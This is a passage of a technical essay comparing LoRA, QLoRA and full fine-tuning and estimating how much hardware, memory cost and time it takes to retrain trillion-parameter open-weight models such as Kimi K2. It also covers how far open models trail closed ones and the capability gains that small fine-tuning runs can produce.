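The frozen weights are stored in 4 bits, but the GPU calculates in 16. Just before it needs a matrix, the program converts those weights back to 16 bits, and it discards the 16-bit copy afterward. Error signals pass back through these temporary weights to the adapters, which stay in 16 bits throughout. Quantizing the frozen weights therefore saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of training operations, and the conversion adds a little computation.

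Dettmers and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB, again 12 bytes per parameter, to under 48 GB, which fit on one professional GPU. They fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer card in less than 12 hours. When an unusually long text would have overfilled the GPU, the program temporarily moved optimizer values to host memory, a limited form of offloading.

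For the running example, the methods compare as follows, leaving out activations:

| 70-billion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 70 billion | 0.27 billion | 0.27 billion |
| Memory | 840 GB | 143 GB | about 39 GB |
| H100s needed to hold it | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Operations per weight per token | 6 | about 4 | about 4, plus conversion |

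Activations still take up memory, because calculating A's gradient requires the input to each adapted layer. In Dettmers and colleagues' breakdown for a 7-billion-parameter model processing one text at a time, the 4-bit weights took 5,048 MB, the adapter took 26 MB, and the gradients of the layers' inputs took 567 MB, or 18 MB with checkpointing. Halving the adapter's rank would have saved only 13 MB. Since a tiny adapter saves so little memory, someone short of it may as well attach adapters to every layer, which Dettmers and colleagues found was necessary to match full fine-tuning.

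The evidence that 4-bit storage does no harm is stronger for small models than for large ones. Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning on models of up to 3 billion parameters and found no consistent difference. Full fine-tuning of larger models was too expensive, so they compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA instead. Across models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was 53.1 percent with 4-bit weights and 53.0 percent with 16-bit weights. But the 65-billion-parameter model scored 63.4 percent before fine-tuning and between 61.8 and 63.9 percent afterward, at either precision. At that size, the test shows that rounding preserved what the model knew, but it gives little evidence about whether QLoRA learns new material as well as full fine-tuning would.

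### Does LoRA learn less?

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each method separately. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages. The others made up to 16 passes over sets of questions with worked answers, which contained 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. The LoRA runs used ranks of 16, 64 and 256 on all layers. The researchers measured what the models had learned with HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

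| Training data | Test | Best LoRA result at rank 256 | Best full fine-tuning result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

When trained on billions of tokens, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as training went on. Its best result on code roughly matched what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the data. When trained on questions and answers, LoRA closed the gap at rank 256, but not always at the ranks most people use. For programming, rank 16 scored 35.8 percent and rank 64 scored 41.7 percent after four passes through the data. For mathematics, rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning.

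The frozen weights also protected older abilities. Biderman and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of code, then averaged their scores on three tests of common sense and general knowledge. The fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5 percent and the LoRA model 61.7 percent. After mathematics training, the two methods scored almost the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods have learned the new task equally well, although it can forget more at high learning rates. LoRA does not prevent forgetting altogether. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), an ordinary LoRA run still made the model substantially worse at its old tasks, and adding a penalty on certain changes recovered about four percentage points.

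Biderman and colleagues also found that the corrections full fine-tuning made to the weights had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. This is evidence against the original guess that a few patterns are enough.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, accepts that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets and examines when this happens. It reports tests of ranks from 1 to 512 on several Llama and Qwen models, again with a separate learning-rate search for each setting. The tests measured the models' error in predicting held-out text, not their task scores. On two public collections of instructions and reasoning examples, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved along nearly the same curve. Lower ranks followed that curve at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner improvement slowed.

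Thinking Machines concluded that LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning if the adapters cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward blocks that contain most of a model's weights, and have enough capacity for the information in the training data. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with the same number of trained weights. LoRA also needs batches that aren't too large, because its performance fell more than that of full fine-tuning as batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help.

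The capacity condition can be checked roughly, because a network can store about 2 bits per weight and a token of training text contains at most about 1 bit that the model doesn't already predict. A rank-256 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 0.7 billion weights, enough for 1.4 billion bits. Biderman and colleagues' 20 billion tokens contain up to about fourteen times that much, so the estimate correctly predicts that LoRA would fall behind. Their 103 million tokens of mathematics are slightly too many for rank 16 and well within the limit for rank 64, which also matches the results. The estimate fails on the programming questions, where a rank-64 adapter scored eight points below full fine-tuning despite having room for over four times the dataset's 73 million tokens. Capacity explains why LoRA fails at anything like pretraining, but having enough of it doesn't guarantee success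 on a small, difficult dataset.

Several groups repeated the comparison in 2026. The largest test is in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) of the AI company Baseten. They trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customers' datasets, using 5,000 examples each time and a LoRA rank of 64. LoRA never achieved a lower prediction error than full fine-tuning in 72 matched pairs, but in the median pair it achieved 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement. The two methods also ended up very close on a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, to which the researchers applied the same settings without further tuning.

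So full fine-tuning does have an advantage on ordinary jobs of this size, equal to about 2 percent of the gain. Poor settings can easily reduce the gain by more than that. When O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter model, the result matched LoRA only after they corrected the learning rate. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) traces some of the conflicting claims about improved versions of LoRA to untuned batch sizes, and reports that plain LoRA can equal or beat those versions with the right batch size. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which covers the narrower job of sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, found only a small difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning under equal conditions. The choice of model and the form of the training answers mattered at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

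### Reinforcement learning at very low rank

In reinforcement learning, the article by Thinking Machines reports no gap between adapters and full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Adapters of every rank tested matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within experimental noise. On a larger and harder set, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the learning curves for adapters and full fine-tuning were almost identical.

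They had expected this from the same kind of arithmetic. When the program only learns whether an answer was right, each attempt provides about 1 bit, however many thousands of tokens the answer contains. One of their runs used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter on that model has 3 million weights. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on about 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. A later variant called TinyLoRA can shrink the trained part to a single number, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

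Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, tested this in November with the same Qwen model and the hardest 5,399 problems from the same collection. They got a strikingly different picture at high ranks:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Larger batches made the collapse worse, and rank 64 then collapsed too. Thinking Machines had used a constant learning rate and seen no collapse at high rank. In Kazakov and Javat's main setup, every method failed with a constant rate, so they lowered it gradually during training. They attribute the disagreement to the combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule, and they don't propose a universal limit on rank. Some of the collapse may come from settings that suit low ranks better, since they used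 the same protocol for all ranks while Thinking Machines picked the best learning rate for each setting.

The two studies mostly agree about low ranks, which are the ranks that matter to someone with little hardware. One disagreement remains, because Kazakov and Javat's best LoRA run scored about five points below their best run with QuanTA. QuanTA is a differently structured adapter that did about as well as full fine-tuning while training under 0.6 percent as many weights. That result comes from one model, and with two other base models of the same size, no adapter got more than 4 percent of the problems right.

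### Full reinforcement learning on a trillion parameters

Reinforcement learning takes more memory than ordinary fine-tuning because one copy of the model generates answers while another learns from them. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes an open-source training system, explains that in full-parameter training the program must also send every changed weight to the answer-generating copies after each update. With LoRA, it sends only the adapter.

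Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active. Full-parameter reinforcement learning on it takes at least 288 A100s with 80 GB each, 256 for training and 32 for generating answers, according to *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, which Jiang (2026) presented at a PyTorch conference in April. This minimum is for 16-bit weights, texts of about 4,000 tokens and no offloading. Jiang, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University and Mind Lab, helps maintain one of the main open-source programs for such training.

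Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. The training state takes about 12,500 GB at 12 bytes per parameter, or 16,600 GB at 16 bytes. A set of 256 A100s has 20,480 GB of memory, which leaves a few thousand GB for activations. The copy of the model that generates answers takes 2,080 GB, which fits in the 2,560 GB on 32 A100s.

Jiang presented this figure as a reason to use LoRA instead. LoRA shrinks the training state and also removes the need for a separate copy of the original model, which many reinforcement-learning methods use to keep the new answers from drifting too far. The program can switch the adapter off for that comparison. With LoRA, the number of operations per weight for each generated token falls from about ten to about eight.

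Adapters on such models can still be large, though, because if every expert gets its own adapter, the number of trained weights grows with the total number of experts, not just the few that are active. O'Neill and colleagues' rank-64 adapters came to 8.4 percent of a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts and 11.2 percent of one with 80 billion. For Kimi K2, Jiang gives 32 billion adapter weights at rank 32, which would take up about 380 GB with gradients and optimizer values, or 3 percent of the full training state.

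### Orbit

*Orbit*, released in May 2026, goes further by combining an adapter with a 4-bit or 8-bit base model. SphereLab, the research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that developed it, reports running reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.6, a later version of the same size, on a single node of eight NVIDIA B200s.

The node has about 1,536 GB of accelerator memory, and a 4-bit version of the model is about 590 GB, according to the model page *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*. Two full copies, one for training and one for generating answers, would fit with about 350 GB to spare. Moonshot itself releases *Kimi K2.6* in 4 bits, so freezing the model in that form loses nothing compared with the published version.

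Machine Heart's *How Orbit Enables Single-Node RL Fine-Tuning*, a summary by a Chinese technology outlet, describes how a training step works:

1. The model, with the current adapter, generates answers to a set of problems, and the program scores them.
2. For the training pass, the program takes the experts that these tokens use in groups of fixed size. It converts one group to 16 bits, does the multiplications, discards the 16-bit weights and goes on to the next group. Converting all the experts at once would overfill the memory.
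3. The backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights and updates only the adapter.
4. The program copies the new adapter into a spare slot beside the old one and switches over when the copy is complete, so answer generation hardly has to pause.

Orbit also uses the same 4-bit weights for training and for generating answers. Many systems use different precisions or different software for the two, and the small numerical differences that result can have large effects in a mixture of experts. In Jiang's example, one expert scores 0.501 and another 0.499 when the model generates an answer, but the order flips when the training software processes the same token. The token then goes through different weights, and the program adjusts a different calculation from the one that produced the answer.

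Here are the two hardware figures for Kimi K2. The H100-equivalents are based on NVIDIA's dense 16-bit speeds, which are 312 trillion operations per second for an A100 and about 2,250 trillion for a B200.

| | Full-parameter minimum (Jiang) | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 288 A100s | 8 B200s |
| Accelerator memory | 23,040 GB | about 1,536 GB |
| Computing capacity in H100-equivalents | about 91 | about 18 |
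| What the run trains | every weight, in 16 bits | an adapter on a frozen 4-bit model |

The number of chips falls by a factor of 36, but computing capacity falls only by a factor of five, because a B200 is about seven times as fast as an A100. A rule that counts chips would therefore show a much larger change than one that counts TPP. The B200 also has more than twice the memory of the A100, and the full training state, at 12 bytes per parameter, would fill 65 B200s. The adapter and quantization thus account for roughly an eightfold reduction in the number of chips, and better chips account for most of the rest.

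### What Orbit has shown so far

The published results come from SphereLab itself. XYZ Labs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* lists three large runs. Rewards and test accuracy rose over about 200 training steps on Kimi K2.6 and over more than 100 steps on DeepSeek V4-Flash. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters, training ran stably within the node's memory but didn't raise the scores. SphereLab attributes this lack of improvement to the base model already being strong on the training problems.

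These runs show that the training fits on one node and can improve a trillion-parameter model. SphereLab hasn't reported a full-parameter run on the same model and problems, so it's unclear how the result compares with full-parameter training. The best evidence is still indirect, and comes from the low-rank results on 8-billion-parameter models and the small losses from 4-bit weights on models of up to 65 billion parameters. Two hundred steps is also short compared with the 10,400 that DeepSeek-R1-Zero took.

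Even less has been published about Orbit's speed. Machine Heart gives figures only for a 4-billion-parameter model, where switching adapters in the background made each step 1.42 times as fast and raised the output of answers by 44 percent. Those figures compare Orbit with itself, and there is no published time per step for the trillion-parameter runs. By contrast, Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports steps of less than five minutes on GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using 28 nodes of H200s and 256 long attempts at programming tasks per step.

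A second team used nearly the same recipe and was more open about the difficulties. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes teaching a 744-billion-parameter model to play a level of Super Mario Bros. One node of eight B200s trained a 16-bit adapter on the frozen 4-bit model, and a second node generated the attempts. At first the 4-bit weights took up 110 GB on each GPU, twice the expected amount, because NVIDIA's software stored a second quantized copy to speed up the backward pass. The engineers removed the copy, which added conversion work to every step. Generating attempts stayed slow because the software couldn't use its two main speedups with this combination of 4-bit experts and adapters. Loading the model took 90 minutes per launch.

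Patronus AI compared 4-bit with 16-bit training on a model cut down to five layers and found practically no difference, either in imitation of recorded play or in reinforcement learning. Its steadiest learning curve also comes from that small model. On the full model, the reward stayed flat, and the best player got 77 percent of the way through the level before dying. The project confirms that a team other than SphereLab can get such a run working on very little hardware, but it is weak evidence that the run makes a large model much more capable.

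Developers also use low-precision training on large systems. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes a method in which the trainer keeps higher-precision weights but rounds them to 4 bits in each forward pass, so that the model learns to work with the rounding. A single node can then generate answers with a model of about 1 TB, but the trainer saves no memory. The developers of the trillion-parameter model *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) used 8-bit numbers for reinforcement learning and found that, in a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this behaved like 16-bit training. Both groups train all the weights and still need many chips.

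Open-weight models have outgrown Orbit's single node. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up at least 1,400 GB, which leaves hardly any room for training on eight B200s. Applied Compute, which has trained Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning, reports that a 4-bit copy for generating answers fits on one node of B300s, which have more memory, and runs well on two nodes. Retraining K3 on one node of B200s would also require offloading.

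## How small a machine can retrain a frontier-scale model, and what stays out of reach?

With a 4-bit model and an adapter, one server with eight B200s has enough memory and speed to train a trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in about half an hour. A single H200 with plenty of host memory would need about half a day. If every weight of the same model were trained, the arithmetic alone would take one H200 a few days, but the training state far exceeds any small machine's memory. Pretraining such a model would take one H200 centuries.

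### Four machines and three jobs

The comparison below uses the dimensions of Kimi K2 (1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion active). The machines are:

- a workstation with one RTX 3090 (24 GB), 256 GB of host memory and one solid-state drive
- a server with one H200, 1.5 TB of host memory and eight drives
- a server with eight B200s, 2 TB of host memory and eight drives
- two servers with 16 H100s between them, each with 2 TB of host memory and eight drives. A treaty proposal discussed later would draw a legal line at 16 H100s.

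Full fine-tuning takes six operations per active weight for each token, and adapter training takes about four. The times for data-center chips assume 40 percent utilization. The times for the RTX 3090 assume 30 trillion operations per second, about 21 percent of the card's listed peak. Yuan and colleagues measured that speed with a 14-billion-parameter model. Where two times appear, the first is for arithmetic alone and the second includes moving data.

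| | Adapter, 100 million tokens | Full fine-tuning, 1 billion tokens | Pretraining, 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.3 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 10^25 |
| Weights and training state | 600–970 GB | 12,480 GB | 12,480 GB |
| Workstation, one 24 GB chip | Needs disk: 5 days, or 10–27 with transfers | Needs disk: 75 days, or 5–15 years with transfers | Needs disk: 10,600 years |
| One H200, 1.5 TB host memory | Fits in host memory: 9 hours, or 13 with transfers | Needs disk: 6 days, or 24–66 with transfers | Needs disk: 800 years |
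| Eight B200s | Fits on the chips: 30 minutes | Needs disk: 8 hours, or 17–48 days with transfers | Needs disk: 44 years |
| 16 H100s | Fits on the chips: 34 minutes | Needs disk: 9 hours, or 9–24 days with transfers | Needs disk: 50 years |

These estimates assume 40 percent utilization, which is generous for a machine that relies on offloading. If the H200 ran at the 264 trillion operations per second that MegaTrain reached on a GH200, the arithmetic would take 50 percent longer.

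### Adapter training

The 4-bit weights take about 590 GB, and training fits on eight B200s or 16 H100s without offloading, even with an adapter for every expert.

On the single H200, the weights sit in host memory and cross the link to the GPU twice per batch, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. At 26 GB/s, the two transfers take 45 seconds in total. With 100,000 tokens per batch, the run has 1,000 batches and takes about 13 hours. With 10,000 tokens per batch, it has 10,000 batches and takes more than five days, and the GPU is idle for most of that time. Large batches are therefore much faster, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA loses more accuracy than full fine-tuning does as batches grow.

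The workstation would have to read the weights from disk, and the estimate of 10 to 27 days assumes 10,000 tokens per batch and a drive that reads 5 to 14 GB per second. Keeping part of the model in host memory would shorten the time somewhat. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, which average about 34 GB each once converted to 16 bits. That is more than the card's memory, so the software would also need changes to convert and use the experts in small groups, as Orbit does.

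A measured run on similar hardware is a better guide. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes adapter training for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, on two RTX 4090s with 48 GB each. The experts stay in host memory and run on the CPU, while the GPUs handle the attention layers. The run used 70 GB of accelerator memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of host memory. It processed 40 tokens per second, so 100 million tokens would take 29 days.

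Smaller jobs are more practical at that speed. KVCache-AI mostly tested the system on datasets of up to 20,000 examples. At 512 tokens per example, a dataset of 20,000 would take about three days. After training on medical questions, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 58 to 79 percent. The adapters had a rank of 8 and covered only the attention layers, an arrangement that performed worse in Thinking Machines' tests. Kimi K2 has about as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, so it should train at a similar speed, but it would need about 2 TB of host memory at 16 bits.

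### Training every weight

A billion-token fine-tune takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, which a single H100 or H200 can do in less than a week. But the training state takes up 12,480 GB. The 16 H100s and their hosts have only about 5,300 GB of memory between them, so the rest has to go on disk.

For each batch, the H200 machine reads every weight from disk twice (4 bytes), reads and rewrites Adam's two averages (16 bytes), and saves the new weight (2 bytes). That makes 22 bytes per parameter, or about 23 TB per batch, which takes eight drives between three and ten minutes to transfer. With 100,000 tokens per batch, the run has 10,000 batches. The drives would have to write about 10 TB per batch, or 100,000 TB over the whole run, enough to wear out most drives. The two larger machines can keep the 16-bit weights in memory, so only Adam's averages go to and from disk. Even so, eight B200s are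 idle nearly all the time, waiting for the drives. Using a million tokens per batch would cut the total transfer time to a tenth, but the model would then get only 1,000 updates.

Using 8-bit Adam and discarding each layer's gradients right after the update, as SlideFormer does, shrinks the training state from 12 bytes per parameter to about 4, or 4,160 GB in total. That fits on one server of eight B200s if it has 4 TB of host memory instead of 2. At a host-memory speed of 200 GB/s, training on a billion tokens would take around nine days. However, this combination leaves out the 32-bit master copy of the weights, and it is unclear how well a trillion-parameter model would learn without it.

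Apart from ZeRO-Infinity's trillion-parameter run, published results on one server involve much smaller models. *OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for mixtures of experts that keeps some experts' training state on the GPUs and updates those experts there. In November, Yang, Lin and colleagues reported training every weight of a 122-billion-parameter model on one server, where MegaTrain and two other systems ran out of host memory. That model is less than an eighth the size of Kimi K2. Yuan and colleagues suggest that adding disks to MegaTrain could make trillion-parameter training possible, but they leave that to future work.

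### Pretraining

Memory-saving methods don't help much with the last column, because compute determines how many GPUs are needed. At 40 percent utilization, finishing 10^25 operations in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s. Together they have 234 TB of memory, nearly nineteen times what the training state needs.

Eight B200s can complete about 2.3 × 10^23 operations in a year, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on more than 5 trillion tokens. The run in the table requires 44 times as many operations. A machine of this size can therefore pretrain a small model or alter a large one that someone else has pretrained.

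### Why reinforcement learning still uses far more chips

Fine-tuning on existing text is easier for a small machine than reinforcement learning, which also requires the model to generate text. Generation uses the hardware very differently from training.

In training, the text already exists, so one transfer of the weights serves the whole batch. When the model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the GPU must run every layer again for each one. It can generate many answers at once, but together they use nearly all the experts, so nearly all the weights have to reach the processor at each step. PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) also describes generation as limited by memory speed, and training as limited by arithmetic and communication.

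Offloading can make a single GPU adequate for fine-tuning on existing text and still leave it nearly useless for reinforcement learning with long answers. If the H200 machine keeps Kimi K2's 4-bit weights in host memory, moving them across the link to the GPU takes 23 seconds. It has to do this for every token, so answers of 10,000 tokens would take more than two and a half days, whether it writes one hundred or one thousand at once. Running the experts on the CPU avoids the link, but reading them from host memory still takes about three seconds per token, or eight hours per set of answers. Eight B200s hold the weights in accelerator memory, which they can read at about 8,000 GB/s each, so they could write the same answers in a minute and a half at best.

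Companies that do this work use much larger machines than Orbit's single node. Prime Intellect used 28 nodes for GLM-5, with 224 H200s that have about twelve times the computing capacity of eight B200s. The company found that generating answers is usually the bottleneck. Its model worked on programming tasks of up to 131,000 tokens, and a single attempt can take a few hours. In some tasks, the model reads about four tokens of files and tool output for every token it writes.

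If speed depended only on computing capacity or accelerator memory bandwidth, eight B200s would take 60 to 85 minutes for a step that took Prime Intellect five minutes, so 200 steps would take nine to twelve days. The smaller machine could only train an adapter, and it would probably take longer than this estimate because it has less memory left for working on many long attempts at once.

*Miles v0.1* describes another run, in which RadixArk, the company behind the Miles system, trained every weight of GLM-5.2 on 64 of NVIDIA's new GB300 chips. The model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Half of the chips generated attempts at command-line tasks and the other half trained the model. Adam's values and the master weights came to 279 GB for each training chip, more than its memory could hold, so the program had to offload them to disk.

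A typical step took 263 seconds, so the run's 100 steps took a little over seven hours. Each step trained on 64 attempts of at most 65,536 tokens. The whole run therefore needed at most 1.7 × 10^20 operations, assuming ten operations per active weight per token to cover writing, checking and training. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in five days at 40 percent utilization. But in seven hours, 64 GB300s can do roughly as much as an H100 at full capacity does in 49 days, so the run used only about 4 percent of what its chips could do. Much of the unused capacity was lost to writing text one token at a time and waiting for the model's tools to respond.

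That run could have used fewer chips. Eight groups of four chips generated the attempts, and each group had a complete 8-bit copy of the model. With only one group, a step might take 35 minutes and the run two and a half days. The 32 training chips would be harder to reduce without an adapter or more offloading. The average reward rose from 0.44 to 0.56, but RadixArk claimed little for this result because it could not distinguish the gain from chance with a single run.

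For the largest open models, well-equipped teams use adapters too. The Miles developers had a training recipe ready on the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, but it trained only LoRA adapters because the model wouldn't fit on their cluster any other way. They did the same for Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

### What host memory costs

Offloading is attractive because host memory is cheaper than more GPUs, but host memory has become much more expensive. The $5 to $12 per gigabyte that Yuan and colleagues gave in April 2026 was already low at the time. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, reported a contract price of $927 for a 64 GB server module in the first quarter, or about $14.50 per gigabyte, and expected it to reach about $1,500 in the third. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers*, from November, reports that the price of a single 2 GB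 memory chip of the same type rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from about $4.35 to $24 per gigabyte. The table applies those two prices to the machines above.

| Host memory | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 GB, for the workstation | $1,100 | $6,100 |
| 1.5 TB, for the single H200 | $6,700 | $37,000 |
| 12.5 TB, for the full training state | $54,000 | $300,000 |

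Retail buyers pay slightly more. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* lists 128 GB at $3,399, or $26.60 per gigabyte.

Accelerator memory has also become more expensive, but not as quickly as ordinary server memory. In the second quarter of 2025 it cost more than four times as much, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported by Evertiq (2025). By late October 2026, Counterpoint put ordinary memory at about $2 per gigabit and expected the newest accelerator memory to reach $4, which would be only about twice as much.

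This hardly weakens the case for offloading on a data-center machine, because buyers can't add memory to a GPU. The alternative to more host memory is another GPU. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, and the same amount of host memory costs about $3,400, a small fraction of the GPU's price.

The rise in memory prices affects cheap machines more. An RTX 3090 sold for $1,499 at its 2020 launch, and the 256 GB of host memory in the workstation now costs about four times that. KVCache-AI's setup needs around $30,000 worth of memory to support two gaming cards. Someone on a small budget now has more reason to store the weights in 4 bits or rent a server for a few hours. Moving data to disk saves less money than it did, since flash memory is also getting more expensive. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast of a 15 to 20 percent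 rise in the fourth quarter.

Memory prices are unlikely to fall before 2028. In November, TrendForce forecast that ordinary memory prices would rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026 and then more slowly through 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Its quarterly figures for 2027 add up to a rise of between 8 and 31 percent over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to level off around the middle of 2027.

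### Which models an outsider can retrain

These calculations apply only if the developer has the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their best models. A company may let customers fine-tune a closed model through its service, but the training then runs on machines the company controls. Unless someone steals or leaks the weights, outsiders can use these methods only on open-weight models.

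Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the best internal ones.

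Three months is near the low end of the estimates of this gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide to ability on new problems.

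The worked example is also smaller than some of the best open models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, including a base version for research and fine-tuning, according to LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). Ergo is about the same size as Kimi K2, with 1.1 trillion parameters, but 55 billion of them are active, so it needs about 70 percent more operations per token. Kimi K3 has a full training state of nearly 34 TB. Its 4-bit weights alone would fill almost all of the H200 machine's host memory, and adapter training would need a server with at least 2 TB.

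## How much can a small fine-tuning run change what a model does?

Small fine-tuning runs matter to oversight only if they change what a model can or will do. Fine-tuning can draw out an ability the model already has but uses unreliably, add an ability it lacks, or weaken the safeguards its developer built in. Small runs clearly do the first and the third. They can also teach a model facts that its developer kept out of the training data, at least for models with up to 7 billion parameters. There seems to be no published case of a small run making a large open-weight model much more dangerous, but the most thorough public test dates from August 2025 and used a model that is weak by today's standards.

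### Gains worth many times the training compute

In 2023, researchers tried to put a common value on techniques that improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it to use a web browser. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed each improvement as extra training compute. Suppose a model trained with C operations scores 40 percent on a test, and a technique raises that to 55 percent. If it would take C′ operations to train a model that scores 55 percent without the technique, then

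compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as many operations to train, so on those questions the fine-tuning helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training operations would have.

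| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
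| Further training on cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For a model pretrained with 10^25 operations, 1 percent is 10^23, which would take eight B200s about five months at 40 percent utilization. Toolformer's fine-tuning used 0.1 percent, which would take the same hardware 16 days.

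The gains are real but limited to particular tasks. The fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but gave no gain on many other language tests. A model that does arithmetic as well as one trained with 20 times the compute doesn't match that larger model in general. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other groups' published scores, not their own experiments, and had little confidence in any single figure.

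The figures are also old. Developers now train models to use tools and reason step by step before releasing them, so an outsider fine-tuning a current open-weight model has fewer easy gains left to make.

### A run on 14 Macs and one B200

A July 2026 run shows how little hardware such a gain can take. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi describes how Pluralis, a company that works on training over ordinary internet connections, used reinforcement learning on a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters. Fourteen Macs in four countries generated the answers, and a single B200 trained the model.

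Macs are suited to generating text because they have more memory than consumer graphics cards. The B200 published a new version of the weights about every ten minutes. The Macs stored the weights rounded to 8 bits, and so few of the rounded values changed between versions that a typical update was 82 MB instead of 9 GB. A home connection can download that in a few seconds.

The model had to answer biomedical questions by searching 16 million research paper abstracts. After 444 training steps, or about 17 hours, it answered 63 percent of new questions correctly on a single attempt, up from 29 percent.

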